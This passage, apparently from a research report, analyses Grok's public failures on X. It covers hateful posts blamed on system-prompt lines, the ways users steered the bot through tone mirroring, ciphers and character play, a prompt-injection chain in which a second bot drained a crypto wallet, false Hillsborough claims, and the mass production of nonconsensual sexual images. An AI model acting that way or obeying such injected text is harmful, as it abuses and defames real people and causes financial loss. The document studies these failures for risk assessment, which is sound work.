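Willison (2025) reproduces the findings. The first line xAI singled out told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second told it to understand a post's tone, context and language and reflect them in its response. The third told it to reply "just like a human", keep the reply engaging and not repeat information already in the post.

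xAI said that these lines made Grok ignore its core values in some cases in order to be engaging, and strengthened any leanings that users had already triggered in a thread, including hate speech. It put particular blame on the instruction about tone, which led Grok to follow earlier posts when it should have answered responsibly or refused.

Suppose three people in a thread are mocking the mayor for closing the harbour bridge, each more crudely than the last. A fourth person tags the bot and asks politely when the bridge will reopen. A bot with no instruction about tone would probably just give the date. If the bot has been told to reflect the tone of the thread, it has three crude posts to imitate and only one polite one, so it may also insult the mayor, even though the person who asked did nothing to cause it.

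The bot's reply then becomes part of the thread. The next time someone tags the bot, the context contains four crude posts, including its own, so each further reply has more hostility to mirror than the last. In several of the worst exchanges in July, users asked Grok to explain a hateful remark and got a more hateful one. Migliarini and colleagues later measured this kind of mirroring of tone.

Training a bot to rank its operator's instructions above a stranger's normally protects it. An instruction to copy the thread undoes that protection, because the bot then obeys its operator by taking its tone from strangers. The third line, which told the bot not to repeat what was already in the post, may have made this worse. It required the bot to add something, and the obvious addition to a thread full of insults is another insult.

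xAI published no failure rates from its ablation, so nobody outside can tell whether the tone instruction accounted for most of the effect or only a little more than the others. The old instructions also contained more than three lines. Ticong (2025), in *Grok's Meltdown*, mentions another that told Grok to be "extremely skeptical" and not to defer to mainstream authority or media. That resembles Musk's own complaints about the bot, and xAI didn't include it among the lines it blamed.

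### Three explanations for July

Musk gave his explanation on July 9, two days before the company's apology. He wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated". Critics pointed to the instructions xAI had openly added over the weekend.

| Explanation | Main evidence | What outsiders cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Users manipulated a bot that was too compliant (Musk) | Leading questions and direct requests came before several of the worst posts | The threads behind deleted posts, and how often similar requests had failed before July 8 |
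| An update brought back old instructions (xAI) | xAI's ablation, and the timing of the Hitler posts | The code, the complete instructions and the failure rates |
| xAI deliberately made the public prompt more provocative (critics) | The published wording, and a measured shift in Grok's political answers | Whether that change alone would have led to praise of Hitler |

Musk's explanation fits many of the posts but doesn't explain their timing. Users had been trying to get slurs out of Grok since March, and they can't all have become much better at it overnight. The explanation also doesn't cover the antisemitic comments that, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk blames "user prompts" for Grok's wave of anti-Semitic posts*, observers saw in reply threads without any clear prompting. And the operator is responsible for the training and instructions that make a bot more or less compliant.

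xAI's explanation fits the timing better. The company also had access to the full input behind every reply, which nobody else did. But it was investigating itself, and the claim of an accident suited it. The first line xAI blamed is the one that Willison found missing from the published prompts. Either the line dates from before xAI started publishing, or it came from a part of the software that xAI didn't publish. Willison also noted that the company was copying its prompts to GitHub by hand, so the public collection could differ from what Grok was really using. In either case, the promise to let the public review every change had failed when it was most needed.

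The company also said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model" (quoted in Wccftech's *Grok meltdown*). This is only partly convincing. The update may have set off the behaviour, but the model's safety training didn't stop it from praising Hitler when it was instructed to match the thread. A model with stronger safety training might have kept the casual tone but refused the content.

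The critics have the most public evidence. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) appeared in Fortune on the morning of July 8, before the Hitler posts were widely known. In it, Lucas Hansen, co-founder of the AI education non-profit CivAI, attributed the bot's more right-wing answers to the new public instructions. Later tests by The New York Times support Hansen on that point. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that, by July 11, xAI's updates had moved Grok to the right on more than half of the newspaper's questions. Grok still leaned left on social topics such as abortion.

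However, a shift in political answers is much less extreme than recommending Hitler. The public instruction also required politically incorrect claims to be well substantiated, and the posts about Jewish surnames were not. The line that xAI blamed has similar wording but no such condition. xAI removed the public instruction on the evening of July 8, which suggests that staff suspected it at the time or removed it as a precaution.

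xAI's account and the critics' are compatible. Both sets of instructions were in the system on July 8, and both encouraged provocation. Even if the old lines returned by accident, somebody at xAI had once written them on purpose. The likeliest explanation is that the old instructions caused the sudden change, that the public ones may have added to it, and that users then took advantage of both.

An independent researcher could have tested part of this. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) adapted a statistical method for detecting a changed prompt from a chatbot's answers alone. A researcher asks the chatbot a fixed set of questions several times, then does the same later. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, averages each batch and measures how similar the two averages are. It then shuffles the answers between the batches many times.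 If the shuffled batches rarely differ as much as the real ones, the real difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and the chatbot has probably changed.

Kröger and Barkett tried this with the published prompt of Grok 4, xAI's next model, and a version they had rewritten to favour a conservative Christian outlook. The method detected all 37 prompt switches and gave no false alarms in the 13 cases without a switch. They couldn't try it on the altered prompt from May because xAI never released it. If run continuously, a test like this might have shown that something changed on the night of July 7. But it can't identify who made a change or why, and even a spelling mistake in a prompt can trigger it.

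### How much of July was manipulation

Nobody can calculate what share of Grok's hateful posts in July users provoked, because X deleted many of the posts, the surviving screenshots are mostly of the most shocking ones, and xAI published no count. The reported cases vary. In the clearest one, a user asked for a plan to break into Stancil's home and Grok provided it. The question under Torba's post was also a deliberate provocation. The Steinberg thread is harder to classify. The troll's reported words were about the dead children and didn't mention Jews, so the antisemitism came either from other people in the thread or from Grok itself.

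"Share" can also mean either the percentage of hateful replies that followed a provocation or the percentage that would not have happened without the update. If, to use invented numbers, users had provoked 80 of 100 hateful replies, and the previous instructions would have produced only 5 of those 100 in the same threads, the update would have been necessary for the other 95. The two shares, 80% and 95%, add up to more than 100% because most of the replies needed both causes.

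xAI could answer both questions from its logs. To answer the first, it could sort the replies by whether hate or a request for hate was already in the thread. To answer the second, it could run the same threads through the earlier instructions, much as it did in its ablation. Until it publishes such figures, the evidence supports only a rough judgement. Users provoked many of the worst posts, but the sudden outbreak came from the operator's own change.

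### Hateful replies in 2026

Grok still produced hateful posts after xAI announced a check on hate speech in July 2025. In early March 2026, X users began asking it for "vulgar" comments about football clubs and religions. *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government* (Harris, 2026) describes a Sky News analysis that found racist and obscene replies about Islam and Hinduism. A Sky Sports version of the report adds that Grok falsely blamed Liverpool supporters for the Hillsborough disaster of 1989, in which 97 fans died. Police had originally blamed the fans, but new inquests found in 2016 that the victims had been unlawfully killed. Other posts mocked the Munich air disaster of 1958 and the death of the footballer Diogo Jota. The posts came two months after an uproar over Grok's sexualised edits of photographs of women.

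*X investigating after 'offensive Grok posts'* (Vurley, 2026) reports that Liverpool and Manchester United complained about Grok's posts and that X opened an investigation. On March 9, Inside World Football's *Grok's offensive Man Utd and Liverpool posts condemned* reported that X had removed some of the posts but others were still visible.

These users openly asked Grok for abuse and got it without any trick, so they were responsible for the vulgarity. But the reports describe requests for crude jokes, not for a false account of Hillsborough, so Grok may have added the false claims by itself. Those claims are also more harmful than the vulgarity, because they repeat a discredited accusation that the victims' families had spent decades fighting.

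LBC reports that when users objected to the Hillsborough post, Grok replied that it wasn't hate speech under UK law because football fans aren't a protected group. A filter based on that definition would allow insults to disaster victims. It should still have blocked the posts about Islam and Hinduism, since the same reply listed religion as a protected characteristic. Sky found that Grok didn't answer some requests for vulgar comments, possibly because xAI had started blocking certain words. If so, users could probably get around the block by using different words.

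In August 2026, users wrote a false criminal accusation against Musk, or a call to assassinate him, in their profiles and asked Grok to repeat the profile text. IBTimes UK reported on August 15 that Grok had posted both that week and that the posts had spread widely. Users were responsible for practically everything in this incident, including the wording. The request looked harmless, as the ciphers had in spring 2025, and the offensive words appeared in plain text only in Grok's reply.

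IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) reports Grok's own explanation, a "prompt-injection glitch". That label may be wrong, because Grok reportedly copied the profile text at the user's request, much as Tay had done ten years earlier, rather than obeying an instruction hidden in the profile. Rehberger's warning about planted instructions in profile data therefore remains unproven. The distinction matters for the repair, because training a model to ignore instructions in profiles won't stop it from repeating profile text when a user asks. An operator could leave profile text out of the context, or check each reply for threats and accusations before the bot posts it.

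## Why posting in public raises the risk

Few people had probably seen the accusation against Musk in a user's X profile before Grok repeated it publicly in August 2026. In a private chat, the same reply would have reached only the person who wrote the accusation. The argument that public chatbots are riskier compares the same model and reply in public and private settings. According to this argument, failures are more likely in public, and each one tends to do more harm.

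### Why failures become more likely

Anyone with an account can prompt the chatbot. *Grok in the Wild* counted more than 7.1 million posts calling on Grok in the last week of August 2025, an unusually busy week. Most people who call on Grok want information, but Bobek and colleagues classed 0.4% of requests in spring 2025 as harassment. At that rate, 7.1 million posts would include about 28,000 harassing requests.

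In a public thread, one stranger's post can steer the reply that another person gets. In a private chat, this can happen only through pages or files that the chatbot reads. This difference matters more than open access, since popular private chatbots also take requests from millions of strangers.

An audience also gives people a reason to manipulate a chatbot. Migliarini and colleagues note that people usually use private chats for practical purposes, while on a social network they also manage how they look to others. Some requests in *Grok in the Wild* seem meant for onlookers. One user repeatedly asked Grok for the names of anti-vaccine campaigners who had died of COVID-19, ten at a time, to make a point to everyone reading the thread. Neither study compares how often people attack the same bot in public and in private, so the size of this effect is unknown.

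Public threads also show other people what worked. The request that caused a failure usually appears directly above the reply, where others can copy it, and hundreds of people joined in against remoteli.io within a day. Tricks for private chatbots spread too, as they did at the Chevrolet dealer, but only after somebody shares them. People also reuse requests that worked for them. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, studied sexualised images of real people that Grok made on X and found that 170 repeat requesters accounted for 56% of the confirmed cases.

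### The arithmetic of many attempts

Suppose each attempt to manipulate a bot succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the others. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all of n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of making the chatbot fail, the chance of at least one failure is about 10% for 100 attempts, 63% for 1,000 and 99% for 5,000. A tester who tries 100 times will therefore probably miss a failure that a crowd trying 5,000 times will almost certainly cause. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) warn in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that standard tests can miss risks that appear only when a model handles a very large number of requests.

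Some requests are much more likely than others to produce a harmful reply. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) adapts the formula to account for this. Let F be the share of requests whose chance of producing a harmful reply is at or below some limit. The probability that at least one of n new requests exceeds the limit is 1 − F^n. If 99.9% of requests are within the limit, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 new requests exceeds it. A bigger crowd therefore makes more attempts and is also more likely to find the requests the bot handles worst.

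Published tests of indirect prompt injection show how well the simple formula fits, though they tested models working as agents, not as public chatbots. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for an older Anthropic model.

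| Model | Success on one attempt | Number of attempts | Formula predicts | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |

The measured rates are all lower than the formula predicts. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, offer a likely reason. They analysed repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 harmful requests and found that the formula held for each individual request. The average across requests rose more slowly because some requests almost never worked, however often the attacker tried.

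For example, suppose people try to make a bot fail on ten topics. On one topic each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and on the other nine no attempt ever succeeds. The average success rate is 0.1%, so the formula gives a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts on a topic will succeed. The actual chance, averaged over the ten topics, is only 10%, because the bot almost certainly fails on the weak topic and never fails on the others. But the operator still faces the higher risk, because a crowd spreads its attempts across topics. If 1,000 people each make one attempt on a topic chosen at random, about 100 will choose the weak one, and the chance that at least one of them succeeds is again about 63%.

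Copying and repairs also break the assumption that attempts are independent. Once a trick has worked in public, other people repeat it, and the success rate jumps. If copies of the trick work half the time, 200 of them will produce about 100 bad posts, whereas 200 independent attempts, each with a 0.1% chance of success, would probably produce none. A repair lowers the rate again, perhaps to below where it started.

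Copying and repairs prompted by a failure both come after the first failure, so neither can change the chance of it happening. They determine how many more failures follow, so it matters whether the operator reacts before imitators do. Epic reacted much faster when its Darth Vader swore than xAI did when Grok made hateful posts in July 2025.

Results from open attacks vary widely. *Your AI agent can be compromised* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a competition run by the security firm Gray Swan in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models. Every model failed at least once. Willison (2026) discussed an AI assistant that withstood about 6,000 attempts, and thought that training models against prompt injection was making attacks much harder. He still advised against using such a system where an attack could do irreversible damage.

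### What a public failure costs

The expected harm from a chatbot failure is the chance that it happens multiplied by the harm it would do. That harm depends on how many people read the post, how badly it affects them and anyone it is about, and how long it stays online. If one bot fails half as often as another but each failure reaches ten times as many readers, the first bot does five times as much harm, other things being equal.

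A public reply carries the operator's name, which can give a stranger's claim more credibility. Migliarini and colleagues argue that Grok's replies have implicit authority because users see them as neutral. *Grok in the Wild* found people quoting Grok's earlier posts to support their side of an argument. The operator also bears more responsibility for a public reply because its own account posted it.

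A public reply reaches people who didn't ask for it, and it may be about someone who never used the bot. Fontana and colleagues classed 23% of the people in the sexualised images as private individuals. This figure is rough because the model that categorised people was right only about half the time.

Public bots also combine making harmful content with distributing it. Fontana and colleagues describe four steps that somebody once had to take to spread a fake sexual image:

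1. Find a tool that could make it.
2. Obtain a picture of the person and upload it.
3. Generate the image in private.
4. Post the image somewhere else.

On X, a single public request to Grok can both make an image and publish it. The tool is part of the social network, the original picture is often already there, and the result appears as a post. This removes the delay in which the person might have changed their mind or another site might have refused to host the image.

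Deleting a post doesn't delete the copies, and deletion may come late. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2024 audit by Qiwei and colleagues, in which X quickly removed images reported for copyright but left those reported as non-consensual nudity up for three weeks. Deletion can also destroy evidence. *Grok in the Wild* found that 15% of Grok's replies were gone when checked 48 hours later, mostly where the user's request had disappeared too. A screenshot of the reply may survive without the request that would show who caused it.

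Other programs may read a post and act on it before anyone can delete it. In May 2026 an attacker got Grok to post text that a second bot, Bankrbot, treated as an order to transfer cryptocurrency. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) values the loss at $150,000 to $200,000. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that, according to Bankrbot's founder, only Grok's X account controlled the wallet and nobody at xAI administered it. About 80% of the money was later returned.

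CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* places the danger at the step where Bankrbot took in Grok's text. A filter checking Grok's reply for abuse would probably have found nothing wrong. OECD's *Grok AI Breaks Free, Creates Crypto Tokens, Bankrbot Disables Interactions* (2025) records that Bankrbot's developers had already cut off Grok's access in March 2025, after the two bots created 17 unwanted crypto tokens. But fourteen months later, Bankrbot was acting on Grok's posts again.

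### The same reply in three settings

Suppose a chatbot falsely says that the mayor took a bribe to close the harbour bridge. In a private chat, this misleads one person, and the mayor may never hear about it. If that person shares a screenshot, the claim may reach thousands, but they can see that a user posted it and may doubt that the screenshot is real. In a public thread, the chatbot makes the accusation from the operator's own account, in front of people already arguing about the bridge.

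| | Private chat | Screenshot of a private chat | Public thread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who publishes the reply | Nobody | The user | The operator's account |
| Who can read it at first | The user | The user's followers | Anyone who opens the thread |
| Whether outsiders can verify it | No | Rarely, because people can fake or crop images | Yes, until someone deletes it |
| What the operator can do | Correct it in the chat | Respond, or ask for its removal | Delete the post, but not the copies |
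| Which programs might act on it | Those connected to the chat | Few | Any that follow the account |

### Objections

Posting in public also helps people notice errors. In February 2025, users found the instruction that protected Musk and Trump from criticism, and researchers can study Grok's public replies in ways they can't study private chats. This makes the operator more likely to fix the bot, but it does less to help people who have already read a false reply.

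Community Notes, X's system for letting users add corrections to posts, gives some idea of how long corrections take. A note becomes visible only when contributors with different rating histories agree that it is helpful. Bobek and colleagues studied notes on posts that people had asked Grok about. The first helpful note appeared a median of 21 hours after the post, and only 18.8% of notes ever became visible, whereas Grok usually answers within minutes. These notes were not about Grok's own replies, so they are only indirect evidence of how quickly people would correct the bot. A correction also can't undo people's exposure to a sexual image.

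Few people may read a bot's public reply. In *Grok in the Wild*, the median reply had 20 views after 48 hours, although the average was 147 because a few replies had far more. The average matters more for total harm, and a shocking reply is more likely than an ordinary one to attract attention. The DPD screenshots came from a private chat, but far more people saw them than see a typical Grok reply, so a reply's reach can depend more on whether people share it than on where it first appeared.

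Private chats can also do more serious harm because nobody is watching, whereas in a public thread somebody might notice that a user was in danger and step in. Common Sense Media (2026), a non-profit that assesses technology for families, found that Grok directed users to help or to trusted adults only after the most explicit mentions of self-harm. It also found that Grok's companion characters, which users can chat with in private, encouraged dependency by rewarding regular use. Common Sense Media was worried about public posting too, because Grok's place inside X makes it easy for AI-generated material to go viral.

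These objections refute the general claim that public chatbots are more dangerous than private ones. The narrower claim, that the same failure usually does more harm in public, still holds for abuse, false accusations and images of real people. Reach is the weakest reason for it, since most replies have few readers. Open access and copying affect private chatbots too, although public threads make copying easier. An audience plausibly encourages people to manipulate a chatbot, but this effect has not been measured. A deleted post stays available only if someone has copied it.

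The strongest reasons are that the bot posts under its operator's name, that it publishes a reply as soon as it writes one, and that other programs can act on its posts. These reasons come from how a public bot works, so they apply even when a post has only a few readers. They also favour checking a reply before it appears, as Fontana and colleagues recommend for images, because deleting it later can't recover a payment or make people forget what they saw.

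## What large samples of Grok's public posts show

Because screenshots can't give a failure rate, several groups have collected Grok's posts on X in bulk and counted what they contained.

### How often Grok's text is toxic

Migliarini and colleagues' collection, @GrokSet, contains 1,098,394 posts in 182,707 threads from March to early October 2025. The researchers searched for Grok's replies in six-hour blocks of each day, then followed the threads upwards to recover the earlier posts. People wrote more than half of the posts.

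The researchers searched Grok's replies for harmful language using Detoxify, a classifier that scores text for several kinds of abuse. It flagged 366 replies, or 0.09%, which implies that the collection holds roughly 400,000 replies by Grok. Detoxify labelled 150 of them as obscene, 117 as generally toxic, 63 as insults and 36 as sexually explicit. It labelled none as severe toxicity, a threat or an identity attack (abuse aimed at a group such as a religion or an ethnic minority).

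Three people then read all 366 replies and the posts that led to them. Most followed the two patterns already described, in which users asked Grok to play a character or wrote to it in aggressive slang. In one thread, a politician had offered sympathy after deadly rain in Nepal. A user asked Grok to translate the message with swear words in the style of the rapper Snoop Dogg, and Grok did. In another, a user asked why a dead animal's feet moved in boiling water, then swore at Grok, which replied with a factual explanation full of profanity.

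Both replies are crude, and the first is tasteless, but neither attacks anyone. The 0.09% therefore measures toxic language, and some of the replies it counts did little harm. The reviewers found no case in which Grok obeyed a direct request for dangerous help, such as instructions for a bomb. Grok also tended to deflect attempts to provoke it. When a user joked about sending AI on a three-day drinking spree, Grok pointed out that it had no body and offered to analyse cocktail recipes.

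*Grok in the Wild* measured an average of about 13,000 Grok replies an hour in autumn 2025. At that volume, even 0.09% amounts to about 280 toxic replies a day.

Migliarini and colleagues also compared posts within the same conversation, excluding the first post, and found that Grok's posts received 8.3% fewer likes and 37.5% fewer replies than people's.

### Why the sample contains so little from July 2025

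The collection covers July 2025, when Grok praised Hitler, yet it contains no reply labelled as an identity attack. Migliarini and colleagues give survivorship bias as one reason. The worst replies are the most likely to disappear before a researcher can collect them, and X did delete many of the July posts. The surviving replies therefore look milder than what Grok posted, so the researchers call their rate a conservative lower bound.

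Deletion may not be the main reason, because the sample was also smaller than usual in July. The researchers usually collected up to 300 conversations per six-hour block, but that month they collected only about 150 while they tested changes to their software. The update that xAI blamed was live for 16 hours, long enough to collect about 400 conversations, or about 900 Grok replies at the collection's average of just over two per conversation. If Grok was already posting 13,000 replies an hour, it wrote about 210,000 in those 16 hours, and the sample included roughly one in 230. Even if 1,000 of those 210,000 replies had been hateful and nobody had deleted any, the sample would have contained only about four.

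The labelling could then have hidden those four. If a reply scored above 0.9 for general toxicity, the software checked it against specific categories in a fixed order and stopped at the first match. Obscenity came second, with a lower threshold of 0.6, and identity attack came last. The software could therefore label a reply that swore at Jewish people as obscene without checking it for an identity attack. The zero for identity attack means only that no reply reached that check and matched.

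Some of the July posts might not have reached the first threshold. For example, Grok's remark about people with certain surnames, "often Jewish", contains no swear word or direct insult, and its meaning depends on the thread and on a meme. The two Detoxify models are also limited to English and six other languages. They don't cover Hindi or Arabic, which made up 11.6% of the requests that Bobek and colleagues collected that spring.

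Nobody has measured how much each of these reasons contributed. A researcher could easily test one of them by running Detoxify on the July posts preserved in news reports. If those posts scored low, Detoxify would have missed them even in a complete archive.

### What people ask Grok to do

Bobek and colleagues studied requests more closely than replies. They sampled Grok's replies minute by minute and kept the 169,137 exchanges for which they could still retrieve both the request and the reply. They then used Gemma 3, a Google language model, to assign one purpose to each request. The most common purpose was getting information (36.6%), followed by checking a claim (17.8%), debate (12.5%) and humour (9.9%). Another 4.4% were requests for Grok to explain, summarise or translate something. About three-quarters of the users called on Grok only once.

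The harassment category contains 0.4% of requests, which is too few to measure precisely this way. If Gemma had wrongly put one ordinary request in 500 into it, those errors would make up half the category. The study also left out deleted posts, and people may be more likely to delete harassment than a question about a film. The category also doesn't cover all manipulation. Its examples include asking Grok to make a person in a picture bald and obese, or to define a word "for this idiot", but a user who tricks Grok into decoding a slur may not seem to be harassing anyone.

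A count of requests also misses failures that the operator causes. The questions that drew Grok's "white genocide" replies in May 2025 would look normal in the data.

*Grok in the Wild* examined the roles that Grok plays for its users in 41,735 English-language interactions, collected from August 15 to November 17, 2025, at about 500 a day. The researchers read a sample in full, identified ten roles, and had a language model assign one to each interaction. Grok was an "oracle" that supplied information in 34.6% of interactions, an "advocate" for the user's side of an argument in 19.4%, an "adversary" in 12.2%, and a "truth arbiter" in 11.2%.

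The adversary figure covers conversations in which Grok disagreed with a user, so it should not be read as a rate of attacks on the bot. Sometimes Grok had sided with someone else in the thread, sometimes the user was trying to correct a bias or an outdated fact, and occasionally the two had a civil debate. Grok often stood by its answer, and the researchers saw little of the flattery that other chatbots show.

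Manipulation could appear under several of the roles. The "creative partner" role includes users who asked Grok to play a character or decode long messages in emoji. Most such requests are harmless, but character play preceded many of the toxic replies in @GrokSet, and in spring 2025 users got Grok to produce slurs by using ciphers. In the "platform guardian" role, Grok usually agreed when a user asked it to tell off someone who had posted hate speech. That may be welcome when the accusation is fair, but it also shows that one user can direct Grok's criticism at another.

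The share of interactions counted as fact-checking can depend on how a study defines it. *Grok in the Wild* put the share at 21.7%, compared with 17.8% in Bobek and colleagues' data. Indicator's *Grok, is this true* reports that Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand found a share of 7.6% for interactions with Grok and another chatbot, Perplexity, between March and September 2025. The studies also cover different periods, and *Grok in the Wild* let an interaction belong to several categories of use, while Bobek and colleagues allowed only one.

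*Grok in the Wild* collected each reply just after Grok posted it, before most deletions could happen. It did not score the replies for toxicity, but a toxicity count on posts collected this way would have much less survivorship bias than the one in @GrokSet.

### The image-editing episode of December 2025 and January 2026

In December 2025, X users increasingly asked Grok to undress people in photographs, usually by putting them in bikinis or underwear, and Grok posted the altered pictures as public replies. On December 31, Elon Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after, according to the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

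Most of the people in the pictures had not asked for this. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the European non-profit AI Forensics, covers 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between December 25 and January 1. About 95% were replies, and in 97.5% of those the person calling on Grok had not written the post being replied to. In several cases, a teenager had posted a picture of herself with a harmless request, and other users then asked Grok to sexualise or degrade her, which it did.

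Four groups or individuals estimated the scale of the episode, each with their own definition.

| Who counted | Images examined | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000 from December 25 to January 1 | People in minimal clothing, such as underwear or bikinis | 53% of images |
| Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher | Images Grok posted in 24 hours in early January | Sexually suggestive or undressed images | About 6,700 an hour |
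| The New York Times | 525,000 from January 1 to 7 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million in nine days |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 from December 29 to January 8 | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65%, or 3 million in eleven days |

Oh's figure comes from Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). The highest and best-known estimate, 3 million sexualised images, comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that studies online hate and disinformation. CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 images and used AI to help classify them. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, were sexualised. CCDH reached its total by applying that share to its estimate of all the images Grok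 made in the period, about 4.6 million.

If the sample was random and the labels were right, it is large enough that the margin of error on the 65% is only about 0.7 percentage points, or some 30,000 images either way. The estimate for children is less certain because it depends on only 101 images, which CCDH scaled up to more than 23,000. Given sampling error alone, the true number could be anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

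The definition makes a much bigger difference. CCDH counted an image as sexualised if it showed somebody in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. This would include an image of an adult in swimwear that they had asked Grok to make of themselves. The Star's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualised images, research says* (2026) notes that CCDH did not say how many images lacked the consent of the people in them. The number made without consent must therefore be lower than the estimated 3 million, by an unknown amount.

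The New York Times used a narrower definition and a different method. One AI model picked out images of women, a second judged whether they were sexual, and reporters checked a selection by hand. Conger and colleagues call their result conservative. The hourly rates are still fairly close, at about 8,300 sexualised images for the Times, 11,400 for CCDH and 6,700 for the single day Oh studied. Any of these figures supports the conclusion that Grok was publishing sexualised images on a huge scale. For comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual material, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

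AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) stresses that users got these images with plain requests, and argues that the system worked as intended. The users chose their targets, but xAI had put a tool for editing strangers' photographs into a public reply bot without an effective check on its output. Because plain requests were enough, training a model to resist jailbreaks wouldn't have solved the problem.

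Around January 8, X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying users. About a week later, it announced that it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing. AI Forensics found that the share of Grok's images showing people in minimal clothing fell from about half at the turn of the year to less than 10% by January 13 and 14. Conger and colleagues reported that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private.

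### Sexualised images after the restrictions

Fontana and colleagues saved conversations from the page that lists Grok's latest replies, visiting it at random times of day from February 19 to March 27, 2026. They collected about 60,000 conversations a day and just over 2 million in total. Grok had made an image in 51,477 of these, and the researchers could still retrieve the images for 50,041.

A language model, Qwen3.5, processed the text of each of the 50,041 conversations and compared the pictures before and after the edit. It flagged 2,643 conversations (5.3%) in which the user had explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had produced one. One of the researchers reviewed all 2,643 and confirmed 1,526, which reduced the rate to 3.05% and meant the automated count was 73% too high.

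In 57 of the confirmed cases, the users presented themselves as the person in the picture and may have consented. Excluding them leaves 1,469 cases, or 2.94%. The other requests referred to someone else, which makes consent unlikely but doesn't rule it out. The range from 2.94% to 3.05% depends only on whether those 57 cases are counted, so the real uncertainty is wider.

Human review removed false alarms but couldn't recover cases that Qwen had missed, because nobody reviewed the conversations it had passed. The researchers did test Qwen on 200 conversations, half of which it had flagged. It found about 98% of the cases that people identified, which corresponds to about one miss among the 100 conversations it had passed. In the full data, Qwen passed about 47,400 conversations. If it missed one in every 100 of those too, there were some 470 more cases and the true rate was about 4%. A single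 miss is too little evidence for a firm correction, but it suggests that 3% is more likely to be too low than too high.

Human judgement has limits too. Three researchers who labelled the same 200 conversations agreed substantially, but sometimes differed over whether a picture showed a real person and whether an edit made it more intimate. Only one of them checked the 2,643 flagged conversations, to spare the others from seeing so much disturbing material. The missing pictures matter less, because the rate would have been below 6% even if all 1,436 conversations with unavailable pictures had been abusive.

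In 85.9% of the confirmed cases of abuse, the request concerned one person, and 80.9% of the people targeted appeared to be women. By Qwen's rough sorting, content creators made up 25.1% of the targets and celebrities 23.9%, slightly more than private individuals. The public figures came from many countries, and Musk was among the most frequent targets.

Users rarely needed to ask for nudity outright. Many made small changes to somebody's clothing, pose or surroundings, and three-quarters of the cases combined at least two kinds of change. A filter that checks requests only for sexual words would miss many of these cases, because the abuse is clear only from the original picture, the request and the result together.

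Cases appeared throughout the five weeks, mostly at a few per cent of each day's image conversations. Nine accounts were responsible for a fifth of the cases, so blocking repeat offenders quickly would have helped but left most of the problem in place.

### Why the rates are not comparable

CCDH's 65% for January and Fontana and colleagues' 3% for February and March measure different things, so the difference between them does not establish a 95% fall. CCDH counted any sexualised picture, including swimsuit pictures that users had requested of themselves. Fontana and colleagues counted a picture only if the user had explicitly asked to sexualise a real person, Grok had complied and a human reviewer agreed. Their method would have given a lower figure than CCDH's for January too, but nobody knows how much lower. They have no data from before the restrictions and say they cannot tell whether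 the abuse increased or decreased.

The drop AI Forensics found, from about half to below 10%, is better evidence that the restrictions worked, because the same organisation looked for the same thing both times. But it covers only the first days after X limited the feature.

| Study | Rate | Share of what | What counted | Who or what decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Migliarini and colleagues | 0.09% | Grok's replies | Toxic language | Detoxify |
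| Bobek and colleagues | 0.4% | Requests to Grok | Harassment | Gemma 3 |
| CCDH | 65% | Images Grok made | Sexualised pictures of anyone | AI-assisted analysis |
| Fontana and colleagues | 2.94% to 3.05% | Conversations in which Grok made an image | Requested sexualised images of real people | Qwen3.5, then a person |

The choice of denominator can change a rate greatly. The 1,526 cases that Fontana and colleagues confirmed are 3.05% of the conversations with an image, but only 0.07% of all the conversations they collected. The smaller figure is close to the 0.09% for toxic text in @GrokSet, but the two problems may not be equally common, because one study counted conversations and the other counted replies, in different years and with different detectors. The problems also differ in seriousness, since a fake sexual image of a private person does far more harm than an explanation of boiling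 water that contains swearing.

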